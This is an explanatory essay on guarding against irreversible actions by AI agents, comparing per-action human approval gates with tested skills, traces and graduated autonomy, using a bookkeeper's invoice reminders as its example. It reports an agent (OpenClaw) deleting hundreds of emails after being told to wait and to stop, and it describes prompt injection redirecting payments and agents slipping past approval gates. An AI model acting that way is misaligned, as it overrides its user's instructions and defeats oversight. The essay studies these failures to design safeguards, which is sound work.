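# Irreversible actions by AI agents: human approval before each action, or trust in tested skills and capable models

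## What an irreversible action is, and how an agent comes to send an email

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task and chooses its own steps. Agents now write code, manage files, move money and answer email for people and companies. Most of their actions have no lasting effect, or the user can easily undo them. Some actions are irreversible, such as sending an email that a stranger then reads, making a payment that settles, or deleting the only copy of a file.

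People who build and use agents disagree about how to guard against irreversible mistakes. Some want a person to approve each irreversible action before it happens. Others would rely on capable models, tested written procedures, and a full record of what the agent did, much as a manager relies on a junior employee without reading every letter they send. Intermediate proposals would have a second model check each action, or set limits in advance. Email is a convenient case for comparing these approaches because an agent sends trivial and ruinous messages in the same way.

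### The parts of an agent

Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. It plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and adjusts, until it finishes the task or needs to ask the user something. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts. The model is the trained AI that reads, reasons and decides. The harness is the software around the model, which gives the model its instructions, carries out its requests and enforces limits, such as a rule that no expense claim goes in without the user's confirmation. The tools are the services the model can use, such as a mail account or a calendar. The environment is where the agent runs and the files and systems it can reach from there.

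Anthropic's example is an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. Without tools, the model can read a receipt but cannot submit it. On a company laptop inside the company's network, the agent has access to different data than on a personal phone, and more is at stake. Each of the four parts can fail separately, so a well-trained model is still dangerous with a carelessly designed harness or a tool that permits too much.

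### From the request to the inbox

Suppose the bookkeeper of a small company asks an agent to remind customers about overdue invoices. The harness passes this request to the model, along with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one takes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, known as a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its inputs. Other software then runs the operation and returns the result, so the model cannot send anything itself. The first call might fetch the unpaid invoices from the accounting system, the second a customer's address, and the third the earlier correspondence. After each result, the model decides what to do next.

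The agent then writes the reminder. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* describes the service through which agents reach Gmail accounts. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools.) The service has separate tools for creating a draft, changing a draft, sending a message, replying and forwarding. An earlier list of the tools, in Google's *MCP Reference*, has no tool for sending, so a person had to open Gmail and send the message, which the agent can now do itself. The model's calls for drafting and sending are similar, since both need an address, a subject and some text, but the mail system saves the message after one and delivers it after the other.

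An email draft stays in the user's account until it is sent, when the sender's mail server contacts the recipient's server to deliver it. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the internet standard for transferring mail, gives a sample exchange. The sending server names the sender and each recipient, and the receiving server accepts or refuses each recipient. The sending server then transmits the text, and the receiving server replies "250 OK". The sender can abandon the exchange before the text has gone, but the standard has no command for recalling a message once the receiving server has accepted it and someone else's machine holds a copy.

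The server refuses Green because it checks whether the address exists, which is the only check on the recipient in the exchange. An address that exists but belongs to the wrong person gets the same "OK" as the right one.

### Three classes of action

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can fully undo without unreasonable effort or expense. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent concerned must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

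An edited draft meets all three if the earlier version still exists, so the user can undo the edit. But undoing it can also erase other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the experimenters then restored the saved copy. This returned the file to its original state, which removed the agent's edit but also erased the second writer's work in all four trials.

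Other actions are compensable, meaning that someone can make up for their effects without erasing them. A refund does not erase a mistaken charge, but it leaves the customer and the company with an outcome both can accept, at a cost the company can know beforehand. The idea comes from database research. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on limiting the risks of agents' tool calls, traces it to the "saga" that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga is a long job split into steps, each with a compensating step that the system can run if a later one fails.

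The remaining class consists of actions that nobody can take back, and the clearest case is disclosing information to an outsider. Vanlightly observes in *Remediation* that once the wrong recipient has read an email, that person cannot unread it. The sender can ask for deletion but cannot enforce the request or check that the recipient complied. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) also lists settled financial transactions and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

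Whether an action can be undone doesn't determine how serious a mistake is. A misspelled greeting in a delivered email is permanent but harmless. A large payment to the wrong supplier may eventually be returned and still leave the company unable to pay its staff that month. An action is consequential if getting it wrong could do real harm, whether or not anyone can undo it, and the hard cases are actions that are both consequential and irreversible.

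The two classifications disagree about sent emails. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the agent can delete the stored message afterwards. Under the policy that Waghmare and Sufi suggest, an agent may take compensable actions within a budget that someone has approved in advance, but may never take an irreversible one on its own authority. Depending on how emails are classified, the bookkeeper could have to make one decision or two hundred.

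Sorting tools into these classes also takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of them with suggestions from an AI model. Of the 148 tools that Sufi rated, 75 kept the same class, 67 received a more cautious one and six a less cautious one. Much of the difference came from assumptions about whether an outsider might see the result and who could repair it. One reviewer's ratings cannot show which labels are right, but they suggest that a tool's name is not enough to classify it.

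### Two hundred invoices

The bookkeeper's agent emails 200 customers, and a few of the messages are wrong. One asks for 4,500 dollars where the customer owes 450. Another goes to a customer whose name is similar to the intended recipient's, and who now knows that somebody else is behind on their bills. A third has the right recipient and amount, but the agent has attached the company's confidential list of everyone who owes it money.

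The wrong amount is compensable, because the company can send a correction and an apology, and a refund if the customer has already paid. The misdirected reminder and the attached list are irreversible, because in both cases an outsider learned something they were not supposed to know. If the reminder had gone to a colleague in the accounts department, on the company's own mail server, an administrator could have deleted it and nothing would have left the company. So although the agent uses the same tool each time, an email can fall into any of the three classes, depending on who receives it and what it contains.

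This is a problem for any scheme that relies on the agent to identify its own dangerous messages. The agent could recognize the second reminder as a disclosure only if it knew the address was wrong, in which case it would not have used the address. A rule that covers every outgoing message avoids this problem, but it also stops all the correct reminders.

A more capable model does not help once the message has been sent. This point is central to Zhai and colleagues' argument. They argue that when a compensable action turns out to be wrong, somebody has to bear the burden of compensating for it, and when an irreversible action does, no compensation is possible. Better planning does not change this, but better tools can, and so can putting the irreversible steps last. Their argument leaves open how often a better model would have avoided the mistake, which is what people who trust capable models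 are relying on.

A safeguard can act in three places along the path of the email:

- **Before the action.** The harness can hold the tool call at an approval gate until a person allows or refuses it. A second model, or a rule set in advance, can stand at the same point.
- **Inside the agent.** The model may be good enough to get the message right, and it may have a skill to follow, which is a reusable written procedure for one kind of task. A skill for reminders could require the agent to match every address against the customer's account.
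- **After the action.** A trace, the stored record of what the agent read, decided and did, lets someone find the error and repair what is repairable.

The last of these may be enough to correct a wrong amount, because the trace shows which customers received it and the company can write to them. The trace also shows who has the list of debtors, but knowing that doesn't undo the disclosure.

In some products, a setting determines whether an agent needs human approval before it sends an email. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default asks for the user's approval before it sends, replies to or forwards a Gmail message. In Auto mode, it can send without asking unless the user's organisation requires approval or an automated check flags the action as risky. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

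### How often agents take irreversible actions

Agents now have many more tools for acting on the world. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK government's AI Security Institute and sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something outside the agent, for example by sending an email. These action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether anyone ran the tool. Most action tools are for medium-stakes tasks such as editing files.

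The largest count of what agents do with their tools comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API, and had Claude classify each one. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

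These numbers are reassuring, but less reliable than they look. They cover one provider over a few months in late 2025 and early 2026. The labels are a model's judgements, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data. Where they could validate the labels, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but sometimes reported a human where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures may also miss some human involvement, since a customer may have people review the agent's work at a later stage that the data do not show. Some of the calls were probably tests or simulations.

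The 0.8% also depends on the definition of an irreversible action. Under Zhai and colleagues' definition, customer emails would not count at all. The figure is also a share of calls, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where one job can involve a long series of file edits. Waghmare and Sufi counted tools instead, and 115 of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible according to their draft labels.

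More important, Anthropic had to look at each call separately and could not group the calls into tasks. Irreversible calls can be a small share of all calls and still occur in a large share of tasks. If every task took fifty calls, and the irreversible ones fell at random, about a third of all tasks would contain at least one. In reality they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so fewer tasks would contain any, but those tasks would contain more of them. The bookkeeper's job is work of that kind, because if the agent makes four lookups for every reminder it sends, one call in five is a send.

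If an average of one call in 125 were irreversible, a person could easily approve them all. But if the bookkeeper had to give two hundred approvals in one afternoon, she might not still be reading the requests by number 150. Yet a single message is enough to leak the debtors' list, and having a record of the message won't undo the leak. The dispute is over which safeguard to rely on for which actions.

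## The case for human approval before each consequential action

The most direct way to keep the debtors' list inside the company is to show the bookkeeper each email before it goes out. In *Human-in-the-loop for every write tool*, Chi proposes this rule: "Reads can auto-run. Writes need a human." A read only looks something up, while a write changes something outside the agent. Chi's test is whether the user could undo the action by closing a browser tab. Looking up an unpaid invoice can therefore run automatically, but sending a reminder about it needs approval. Chi was writing for Archestra, which sells such controls.

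### Why ask a person

An agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still do the wrong thing because the user knows something it doesn't. Suppose one of the bookkeeper's customers has agreed by phone to pay next month, but the accounting system still lists the invoice as overdue. Sending a reminder would be a mistake, even with the right address and amount. A better model would make the same mistake, because nobody recorded the agreement where the agent could find it.

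Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Magentic-UI*, about an experimental agent they built at Microsoft Research. In their example, a user asks for a Surface laptop charger and the agent reasonably plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. They expect people to remain essential even when agents become more capable, partly to resolve ambiguities nobody foresaw. But the user in their example corrects the plan before the agent starts work. If the bookkeeper could say at the outset which customers to leave alone, that might do as much good as two hundred approvals later.

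Chi also argues against exempting agents with a good record. An agent that has sent invoices correctly for a month may then read a message containing a prompt injection (hidden instructions that divert it from its user's purpose) and send an invoice to an attacker's address. Its record covers only the inputs it has already seen. This is a good reason to keep requiring human approval after a month without errors, though approval helps only if the attacker's address looks wrong to the reviewer.

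A review also takes only seconds, while some errors can't be undone. Chi calls a thousand confirmations a year "cheap insurance" against one serious incident, but gives no figure for either. Even the bookkeeper's two hundred requests, at ten seconds each, would take her only a little over half an hour.

Chi would spare the bookkeeper most of that by batching. An agent about to send 217 emails should ask once, showing the list of recipients, three sample messages and a link to the rest. This works well for catching a mailing to the wrong list, but poorly for catching a few bad messages in a good batch. If three of the bookkeeper's 200 reminders are wrong, three random samples will include at least one of them less than 5% of the time, so she would have to look through the rest to find the errors.

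Finally, an approval records who answers for the result. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports a complaint by Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, that technology companies escape blame by saying the algorithm did it. That excuse is harder to make when a record shows who approved the action and when. Crawford wanted an audit of the whole chain to establish what went wrong and who was responsible. An approval step alone records only the last person to click, who may be the wrong person to hold responsible, such as a bookkeeper with no say in how the agent works.

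### From the tool call to the decision

Because the model can only request an action, the harness can hold the request at an approval gate indefinitely. It must first determine which requests to hold. In Magentic-UI, a component called the action guard checks every proposed action. The developer has labelled each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The guard asks the user before the agent uploads a file, which is always irreversible, but lets the agent scroll down a page, which never is, without asking. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a second model reads the proposed action and decides whether the user needs to see it.

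Whether an email is labeled irreversible depends on how the agent sends it. A developer can mark a dedicated "send" tool as always irreversible, and the guard will then stop every message. But an agent that works through a web page sends an email by clicking a button, so the second model has to decide whether that click is irreversible. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, warns against relying on a model for this decision if it has read the same untrusted content as the request, because a malicious message could persuade it that the action is low-risk. AWS recommends letting fixed rules decide, with an optional opinion from a model that the rules check again.

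Next, the harness shows the person what is about to happen. For an email, Chi wants it to show the actual recipient, subject, first line and names of any attachments, because a box saying only that "the agent wants to send an email" gives the person nothing to judge. AWS also asks for the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the likely consequences, arranged so that the important facts stand out.

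Chi's version would probably expose one of the bookkeeper's three bad emails, the one with the debtors' list, if the file's name describes its contents. It would miss the wrong amount unless it also showed the 450 on the invoice, because a demand for 4,500 dollars looks normal on its own. It would also miss the reminder to the wrong customer unless the harness fetched the address on file. A reviewer who sees only the email can tell whether it reads well, but catching these errors requires comparing it with the company's records.

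The person then allows or refuses the action, and the harness records the action, who decided, and when. If nobody answers in time, AWS recommends passing the request to someone else or using a safe default, usually blocking the action.

### Sending exactly what the reviewer approved

Suppose the bookkeeper approves a reminder for 450 dollars, and the agent then revises the text before sending it. The log still shows her approval, but she never saw the email that was sent. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design to prevent this.

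They trace the problem to credentials, the passwords or access tokens that let a program act on an account. Before agents, the person who approved a change to a company's software typically also held the credential for making it. Now the agent's process may hold the credential while a person reviews the change on another screen, and nothing forces the agent to wait for the answer. In the proposed design, only a small program called the adapter has the credential. Each approval goes into a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and the adapter acts only if the entry meets four conditions:

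1. The approval belongs to the route the agent actually took through the task. An approval given on another branch of the plan does not count.
2. The decision was made under the same version of the company's rules, and the same earlier ledger entries, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The content is identical to what the reviewer approved. The system checks this with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, which changes if anyone alters the text. If the reviewer edits the email, only the edited version can go out.
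4. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule instead of asking, that shortcut passed its own checks and has its own new entry.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action.

Bindschaedler and colleagues have not run the design in a working company. They tested the part that checks for missing approvals on 999 artificial plans, and it made no mistakes. This shows that the logic catches the faults they planted, but not that it would withstand a real agent. They also reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance to see how many reviews the system could have skipped.

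Reusing a past decision only when the new case matched exactly would have saved 0.9% of the code reviews and 16.8% of the translation reviews. Also letting through short, supposedly low-risk translations raised the saving on translations to 25%, but in roughly 63% of the extra cases, the rule's decision differed from the human reviewer's. Some of those reviewers had only smoothed the wording, so the 63% is not an error rate. The bookkeeper's two hundred reminders, with their different names and amounts, would hardly ever match exactly, and looser matching would let through the differences that the bookkeeper is there to notice.

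The design also depends on keeping the credential out of the agent's reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter. The pause for approval can also fail. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that some widely used agent frameworks had let actions go ahead while a person was still deciding.

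### What the main assistants ask before sending

Mistral, a French AI company, comes closest to Chi's rule. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, its agent, Work, stops before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service, including an email in Gmail or Outlook. The user can choose "Continue", "Always allow" or "Decline", and Mistral tells users to check the recipients, subject and content before continuing. Users can also press a stop button, but Mistral warns that this may be too late if the action has already reached the outside service.

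The "Always allow" option is the weak point because it approves the function for the rest of the session. If the bookkeeper clicks it on the first reminder, the other 199 are sent without her review. Her click replaces approval of each action with a standing rule, a permission set in advance for a whole class of actions. AWS accepts such permissions for routine work if they are narrow and revocable, but advises against any that cover every future action of a given type.

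OpenAI's rules depend more on how the email is sent. *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels for connected apps, such as a mail account. ChatGPT can ask before everything, read freely but ask before making changes, take low-risk actions without asking, or take all supported actions without asking. The third level applies unless another setting overrides it. OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that "may require additional review", which doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will ask every time. The fourth level isn't in the standard account-wide menu but may be available for individual apps.

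In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, a journalist describes approving an email before ChatGPT sent it. The journalist clicked "Details" to see the exact email, then "Allow", and it arrived seconds later. A reviewer in a hurry may skip the "Details" click and approve an email without seeing its exact text.

ChatGPT can also work through websites. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* sets a firmer rule, under which ChatGPT asks for confirmation before sending messages on the user's behalf. In *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, which covers the browser that ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, OpenAI promises confirmation before actions that could be hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a payment. Allowing the agent to visit a website does not remove this requirement.

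Operator, an earlier browser agent from OpenAI, had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it actively on sensitive sites such as email. OpenAI later folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, which kept a watch mode for certain sites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now states that this product is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work and the cloud browser. There, a task can continue after the user has closed the computer, and it pauses when it needs confirmation. The user no longer has to watch, but must rely on the agent to pause at the right moments.

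Anthropic's defaults also depend on how Claude is used. The Gmail connection asks before sending, but the browser extension, Claude in Chrome, defaults to "Automatically approve". Anthropic explains that in this mode Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs the user's approval. A user who wants to review everything has to switch to "Manually approve". Someone used to being asked by the Gmail connection could easily assume that the extension will ask too.

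### Telling an agent to ask first

If a user tells an agent to check before it acts but doesn't change its settings, the agent may still act without approval. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave this kind of instruction to OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers and connect to their email. Yue asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails (Yue's posts, reproduced in Willison, 2026).

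In the screenshot Yue shared, Yue asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, and at 6:01 tells it not to do that. By 6:03 Yue was writing "STOP OPENCLAW", and the agent was still issuing commands to clear out everything old. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer where it was working. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

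Yue says this happened because the inbox was too big. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, the harness compresses the older parts, a step called compaction. The instruction to wait was in one of those parts and was lost. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, where there was presumably little to compress.

An instruction to ask first is text that the model can lose, misread or give less weight than something else. An approval gate is part of the harness, and it holds the action whether or not the model asks. If OpenClaw's harness had held every deletion for approval, the emails would have stayed where they were even if compaction erased Yue's instruction. Yue also would not have needed to shout at the agent, because a gate that blocks by default keeps blocking the action when a request goes unanswered.

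Afterwards the agent apologised and reported that it had saved a new rule to its memory requiring it to show the plan and get explicit approval before executing. The rule may last longer than the original instruction, but it too works only if the model follows it.

This is one incident, and the diagnosis is Yue's own. Windows Central also quotes Yue describing an earlier attempt to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive. Yue was unsure whether one remained. If one did, the model may have followed it rather than forgetting the instruction Yue wanted it to follow. An approval gate would have stopped the deletions in either case.

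### A correct list and an attentive reviewer

People who favour approval concede that it needs two things, and the first is a correct list of actions to hold for approval. Chi sorts tools by their verbs, treating "get" and "search" as reads and "send" and "delete" as writes, but admits that the line is not always clear. Chi says that sending email should never earn an exemption, even for an agent that has behaved well for six months, but elsewhere in the same article recommends letting messages to addresses inside the company go out silently and stopping those to outsiders.

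The second version makes more sense, since an administrator can often retrieve a message from a colleague's mailbox. But the list then has to cover recipients as well as tools, and the agent has to have the right address. An email to a colleague can also do harm before anyone retrieves it, for example by revealing another employee's salary.

Approval also requires a reviewer who pays attention. Chi expects users to be clicking without reading by the fifth request in a minute. Chi considers this worse than having no gate, because the result is the same but everyone believes the emails were checked. AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their ledger can prove that someone approved a specific email under specific rules, but not that the approval was right. It takes experiments to find out how many wrong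 emails a reviewer catches.

These two requirements conflict. Adding an action to the list removes one way a bad email could be sent, but it also gives the bookkeeper one more request to read, leaving less attention for each of the others.

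## The case for relying on tested skills, capable models and records

The case against requiring approval for every action also begins with the bookkeeper's limited attention. In *Earned Autonomy*, Schachter describes building an AI producer for small game studios and concedes that if an agent only writes drafts, its worst error is a bad draft. But the user still has to deal with every message, so the agent saves little effort, and the user soon approves without reading.

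Approval also takes much longer than ten seconds per email if the bookkeeper checks each one against the company's records. At a minute per email, 200 reminders take over three hours, so she saves little or no time compared with sending them herself from a template.

The alternative to human approval of each action is to prevent errors during the work by giving a capable model a good procedure. For example, when an agent writes a payment reminder, it has already fetched the invoice and the customer's account, so a script can compare the draft with them. The script applies the same checks to the 200th email as to the first.

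Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of skills, liken a skill verified in several settings to a tested library function, which is more reliable than newly written code. They cite a benchmark in which curated skills raised success rates but skills that models wrote for themselves did not. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue that a model without a stored procedure works out a long task anew each time and so does it differently. In their view, many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing what surrounds the model rather than the model itself. They don't argue against approval, and they include approval gates in their account of a good harness.

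### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder of files. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one, called SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description and continues with instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. A skill for the bookkeeper's reminders might look like this:

```markdown
---
name: invoice-reminders
description: Emails customers about overdue invoices. Use when the
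  user asks to remind, chase or follow up on late payers. Not for
  new invoices, refunds or disputes.
---

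## Steps
1. Fetch the invoice again, because the customer may have paid today.
   Skip it if it is paid, disputed or marked "do not remind".
2. Take the address from the customer account linked to the invoice.
   Do not search by name, because some customers have similar names.
3. Copy the balance due from the invoice. Attach only that invoice.
4. Run scripts/check_reminder.py. It compares the recipient, amount
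   and attachment with the invoice record. Send only if it passes.

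## Stop and ask the bookkeeper if
- the check fails
- the customer's address changed in the last 30 days
- the balance is above 10,000 dollars
- the customer has replied about this invoice

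## Finished when
Every overdue invoice is sent, skipped with a reason, or on the list
of questions for the bookkeeper.
```

The steps give reasons because, according to Agent Skills' *Evaluating skills*, models follow instructions more reliably when they understand the purpose.

This skill would stop all three bad emails described earlier, including the two that a person reading only the message would probably approve. It would not stop an email to the customer who agreed by phone to pay next month, unless the bookkeeper had marked the invoice.

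The skill also works only if the agent uses it. At the start of a session, the agent loads only each skill's name and description, and it reads the instructions once it decides that the skill fits the task. If the bookkeeper writes "see who still owes us money and write to them" and the agent doesn't recognize that the skill applies, none of the checks run. Even after loading the skill, the model can skip step 4, just as OpenClaw lost Yue's instruction to wait. A company can enforce the check by moving the script into the harness, so that the mail tool blocks any reminder that fails.

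A skill can also change which actions need approval. An optional field, still experimental, lists tools that the skill may use without approval. If the company adds the tool for sending mail, the agent can send reminders without a person approving each one, in products that support the field. Whoever edits the skill is then responsible for a standing rule, perhaps without realising it.

### Testing the skill before it sends anything

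In *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals*, an OpenAI guide, Kundel and Chua (2026) recommend starting with 10 to 20 test requests. Some should name the skill, others describe the job without naming it, and at least one should be a similar request for a different job, such as emailing a new invoice. The tester runs the agent on each request, saves the trace and checks it automatically.

The company could test the reminders using copies of old invoices and a mail tool that stores messages without delivering them. The test cases should include two customers with nearly the same name, a half-paid invoice and a disputed bill. Agent Skills recommends running every case both with and without the skill, from a clean start each time, because a test that the agent passes either way doesn't show that the skill helps.

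Running each test case once isn't enough, because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so completes three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. An agent that gets 99% of reminders right has about a 13% chance of sending a batch of 200 without an error, and at 99.9% the chance is about 82%.

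The tests should check the agent's steps as well as the finished email. For example, the agent might copy the balance from last month's reminder instead of the invoice. If the customer has paid nothing since that reminder, the amount is correct and the email passes. If the customer pays half the next month and the agent takes the same shortcut, its email will demand the wrong amount.

Agents often reach the right result without fully following a skill's procedure. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (Vo, Doshi and Sheinin, 2026) reports 240 runs, across three models and two harnesses, of two IBM skills that divide a company's revenue among its software applications. The final figures were right in 175 runs, but in 162 of those the agent departed from the procedure, for example by leaving out a required phase. Each run had 80 or 104 checks, and many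 of the departures may have been harmless, so the 162 runs should not all be counted as near misses. But a correct result is poor evidence that the agent followed the skill.

A skill can also pass every test because the tests leave out the hard part. *Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?* (2026) describes a release process at Alibaba Cloud that checks whether the tests cover the behaviour the skill specifies before checking whether the agent passes them. Such careful testing seems unusual. *AEVAL* (2026) calls skill testing "overwhelmingly *anecdotal*" and proposes running the tests automatically after every change to a skill.

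A new model is another reason to rerun a skill's tests. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* warns that a skill that worked well last month may behave differently today as models and the software around them change. Changing the harness can also matter. Vo and colleagues wrote two versions of each skill, and in four of six comparisons the effect of switching versions differed between harnesses. These results are tentative because they ran each combination only ten times.

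### Fixing the cause of an error

When an email is wrong, the company can use the trace to find the cause. If a reminder lists an incorrect balance of 4,500 dollars, the accounting system may have returned the wrong figure, or the model may have miscopied the right one or taken the figure from an old message. The company would correct the record in the first case, have a script insert the amount in the second, and tighten the instructions in the third. Correcting the skill prevents the same mistake in every later batch, which a reviewer can't do by rejecting one email.

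Anthropic describes a repair of this kind to its PDF skill. Claude had trouble with forms that have no fillable fields, because it had to place text at exact coordinates. Tests isolated the failure, and the developers changed the skill to work out positions from the text already on the page. Kundel and Chua would add a permanent test for each such fix, so that the error can't return unnoticed.

This is a strong argument for keeping traces and tests, but a weaker one for dropping approval. A company with an approval gate can also learn from the emails it refuses, before a customer reads them. If the company discovers a fault only after a customer has received the list of debtors, improving the skill can prevent later disclosures but can't undo that one.

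### Autonomy earned by track record

Tests before release cannot cover everything, so several proposals start the agent under full review and give it more independence as it proves reliable on the job. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets out four stages for each skill. For email, the agent first observes people at work, then writes practice drafts, then writes emails that are sent once a person approves them, and finally sends emails on its own under monitoring.

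The first promotion needs only a period of observation and a person's authorisation. Later promotions depend on the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. This rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If the company has a validated way to score quality, enough outputs must also reach an acceptable score. A person must then authorise the promotion, but demotion is automatic if the correction rate rises too far. Read literally, these rules would never give a second promotion to an agent that had made no mistakes from the start, because its correction rate could not fall.

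AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* has a similar ladder, on which every agent starts at the bottom regardless of its test results:

| Tier | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Probation | Read and list only |
| Supervised | Make changes, with human approval for high-risk ones |
| Trusted | Execute and modify, while the system flags anomalies for review |
| Autonomous | Use everything, with an audit afterwards |

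AWS calculates a score from the agent's last 50 actions, and the score must stay high throughout that period before the agent moves up. AWS demotes the agent immediately if the safety part of the score falls below its minimum. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, also includes automatic demotion, for example when a model upgrade makes the results worse.

Schachter keeps a separate score for each kind of task, so an agent's good record on expense reports doesn't count toward its score on customer emails. The counts of successes and failures both start at 1. An approval adds 1 to the successes, and a rejection adds 2 to the failures. Trust is successes divided by the sum of the two counts, and uncertainty is 2 divided by the same sum. An agent can qualify to act alone once trust is at least 0.85 and uncertainty is at most 0.15.

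Under these rules, twelve approvals in a row are enough, because trust is then 13/14, or 0.93, and uncertainty is 2/14, or 0.14. A customer email may still need approval after a further calculation that includes the stakes. But that calculation multiplies the stakes by the uncertainty, so the stakes count less as the record grows.

Schachter found that an approval can hide a failure. Agents were earning the right to act alone when users approved their email drafts, even if the users had largely rewritten the drafts first. Schachter now measures how much of the text the user changed and gives less credit for heavily edited drafts.

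### How many clean emails are enough

Suppose the agent has sent *n* reminder emails, somebody has checked each one properly, and none was wrong. If the error rate is *p* and the emails are independent, the probability of this record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

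So 300 clean emails support the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support "below 0.1%". Shorter records support much less:

| Clean emails in a row | Error rate still possible | Wrong emails in the next 200, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 52 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 12 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

These are upper limits, and the agent's actual error rate may be far lower. But an agent can send a first batch of 200 emails without a mistake and then get three wrong in the next batch, as happened to the bookkeeper. Fifty perfect actions, the whole of AWS's scoring period, cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 6%. At 200 reminders a month, the agent would need 15 months to reach 3,000, and even at an error rate of 0.1% it would then send two or three wrong emails a year.

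*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the same formula to agents and points out that their actions are rarely independent. If the accounting system exports last week's balances, every reminder in the batch may be wrong, so 200 correct emails from one correct export are closer to one trial than to 200. Simulated runs have the same problem. Running 20 test cases 150 times each produces 3,000 results but covers only 20 situations.

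The calculation also holds only if future cases resemble past ones. A record of 3,000 ordinary reminders may include no customer who pays in another currency, so the company can't use it to judge how the agent would handle one. If the company changes its accounting software, or a stranger starts writing to the agent, the inputs will differ from those behind the record. If the model changes, the record belongs to a different agent. After one provider's update, the quality of an agent's emails dropped noticeably, and Schachter's system took up to two weeks to return the agent to drafting. The bookkeeper's agent could send a whole batch of reminders in that time. Running the tests before the switch might have caught the problem sooner.

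A harder problem is that the record depends on the reviewer. If the bookkeeper catches the bad emails, the ones that go out are correct because of her, and we can't tell from them how the agent would do alone. If she has stopped reading, the agent's record looks perfect even if it makes mistakes. People who argue that approval fatigue makes approvals worthless can't also count 300 approvals as 300 correct emails. Weber and Taneja acknowledge the problem and recommend planting occasional errors to see whether the reviewer notices. A company could also measure the agent's errors directly by having someone compare a random sample of sent emails with the invoices.

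### What experienced users do

Anthropic's study of agent use shows what people choose when they don't have to approve everything. Claude Code, its coding agent, asks before each action by default, but users can switch to full automatic approval. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did so in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Users also interrupted Claude more as they gained experience, in 5% of turns at around 10 sessions and about 9% later on. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

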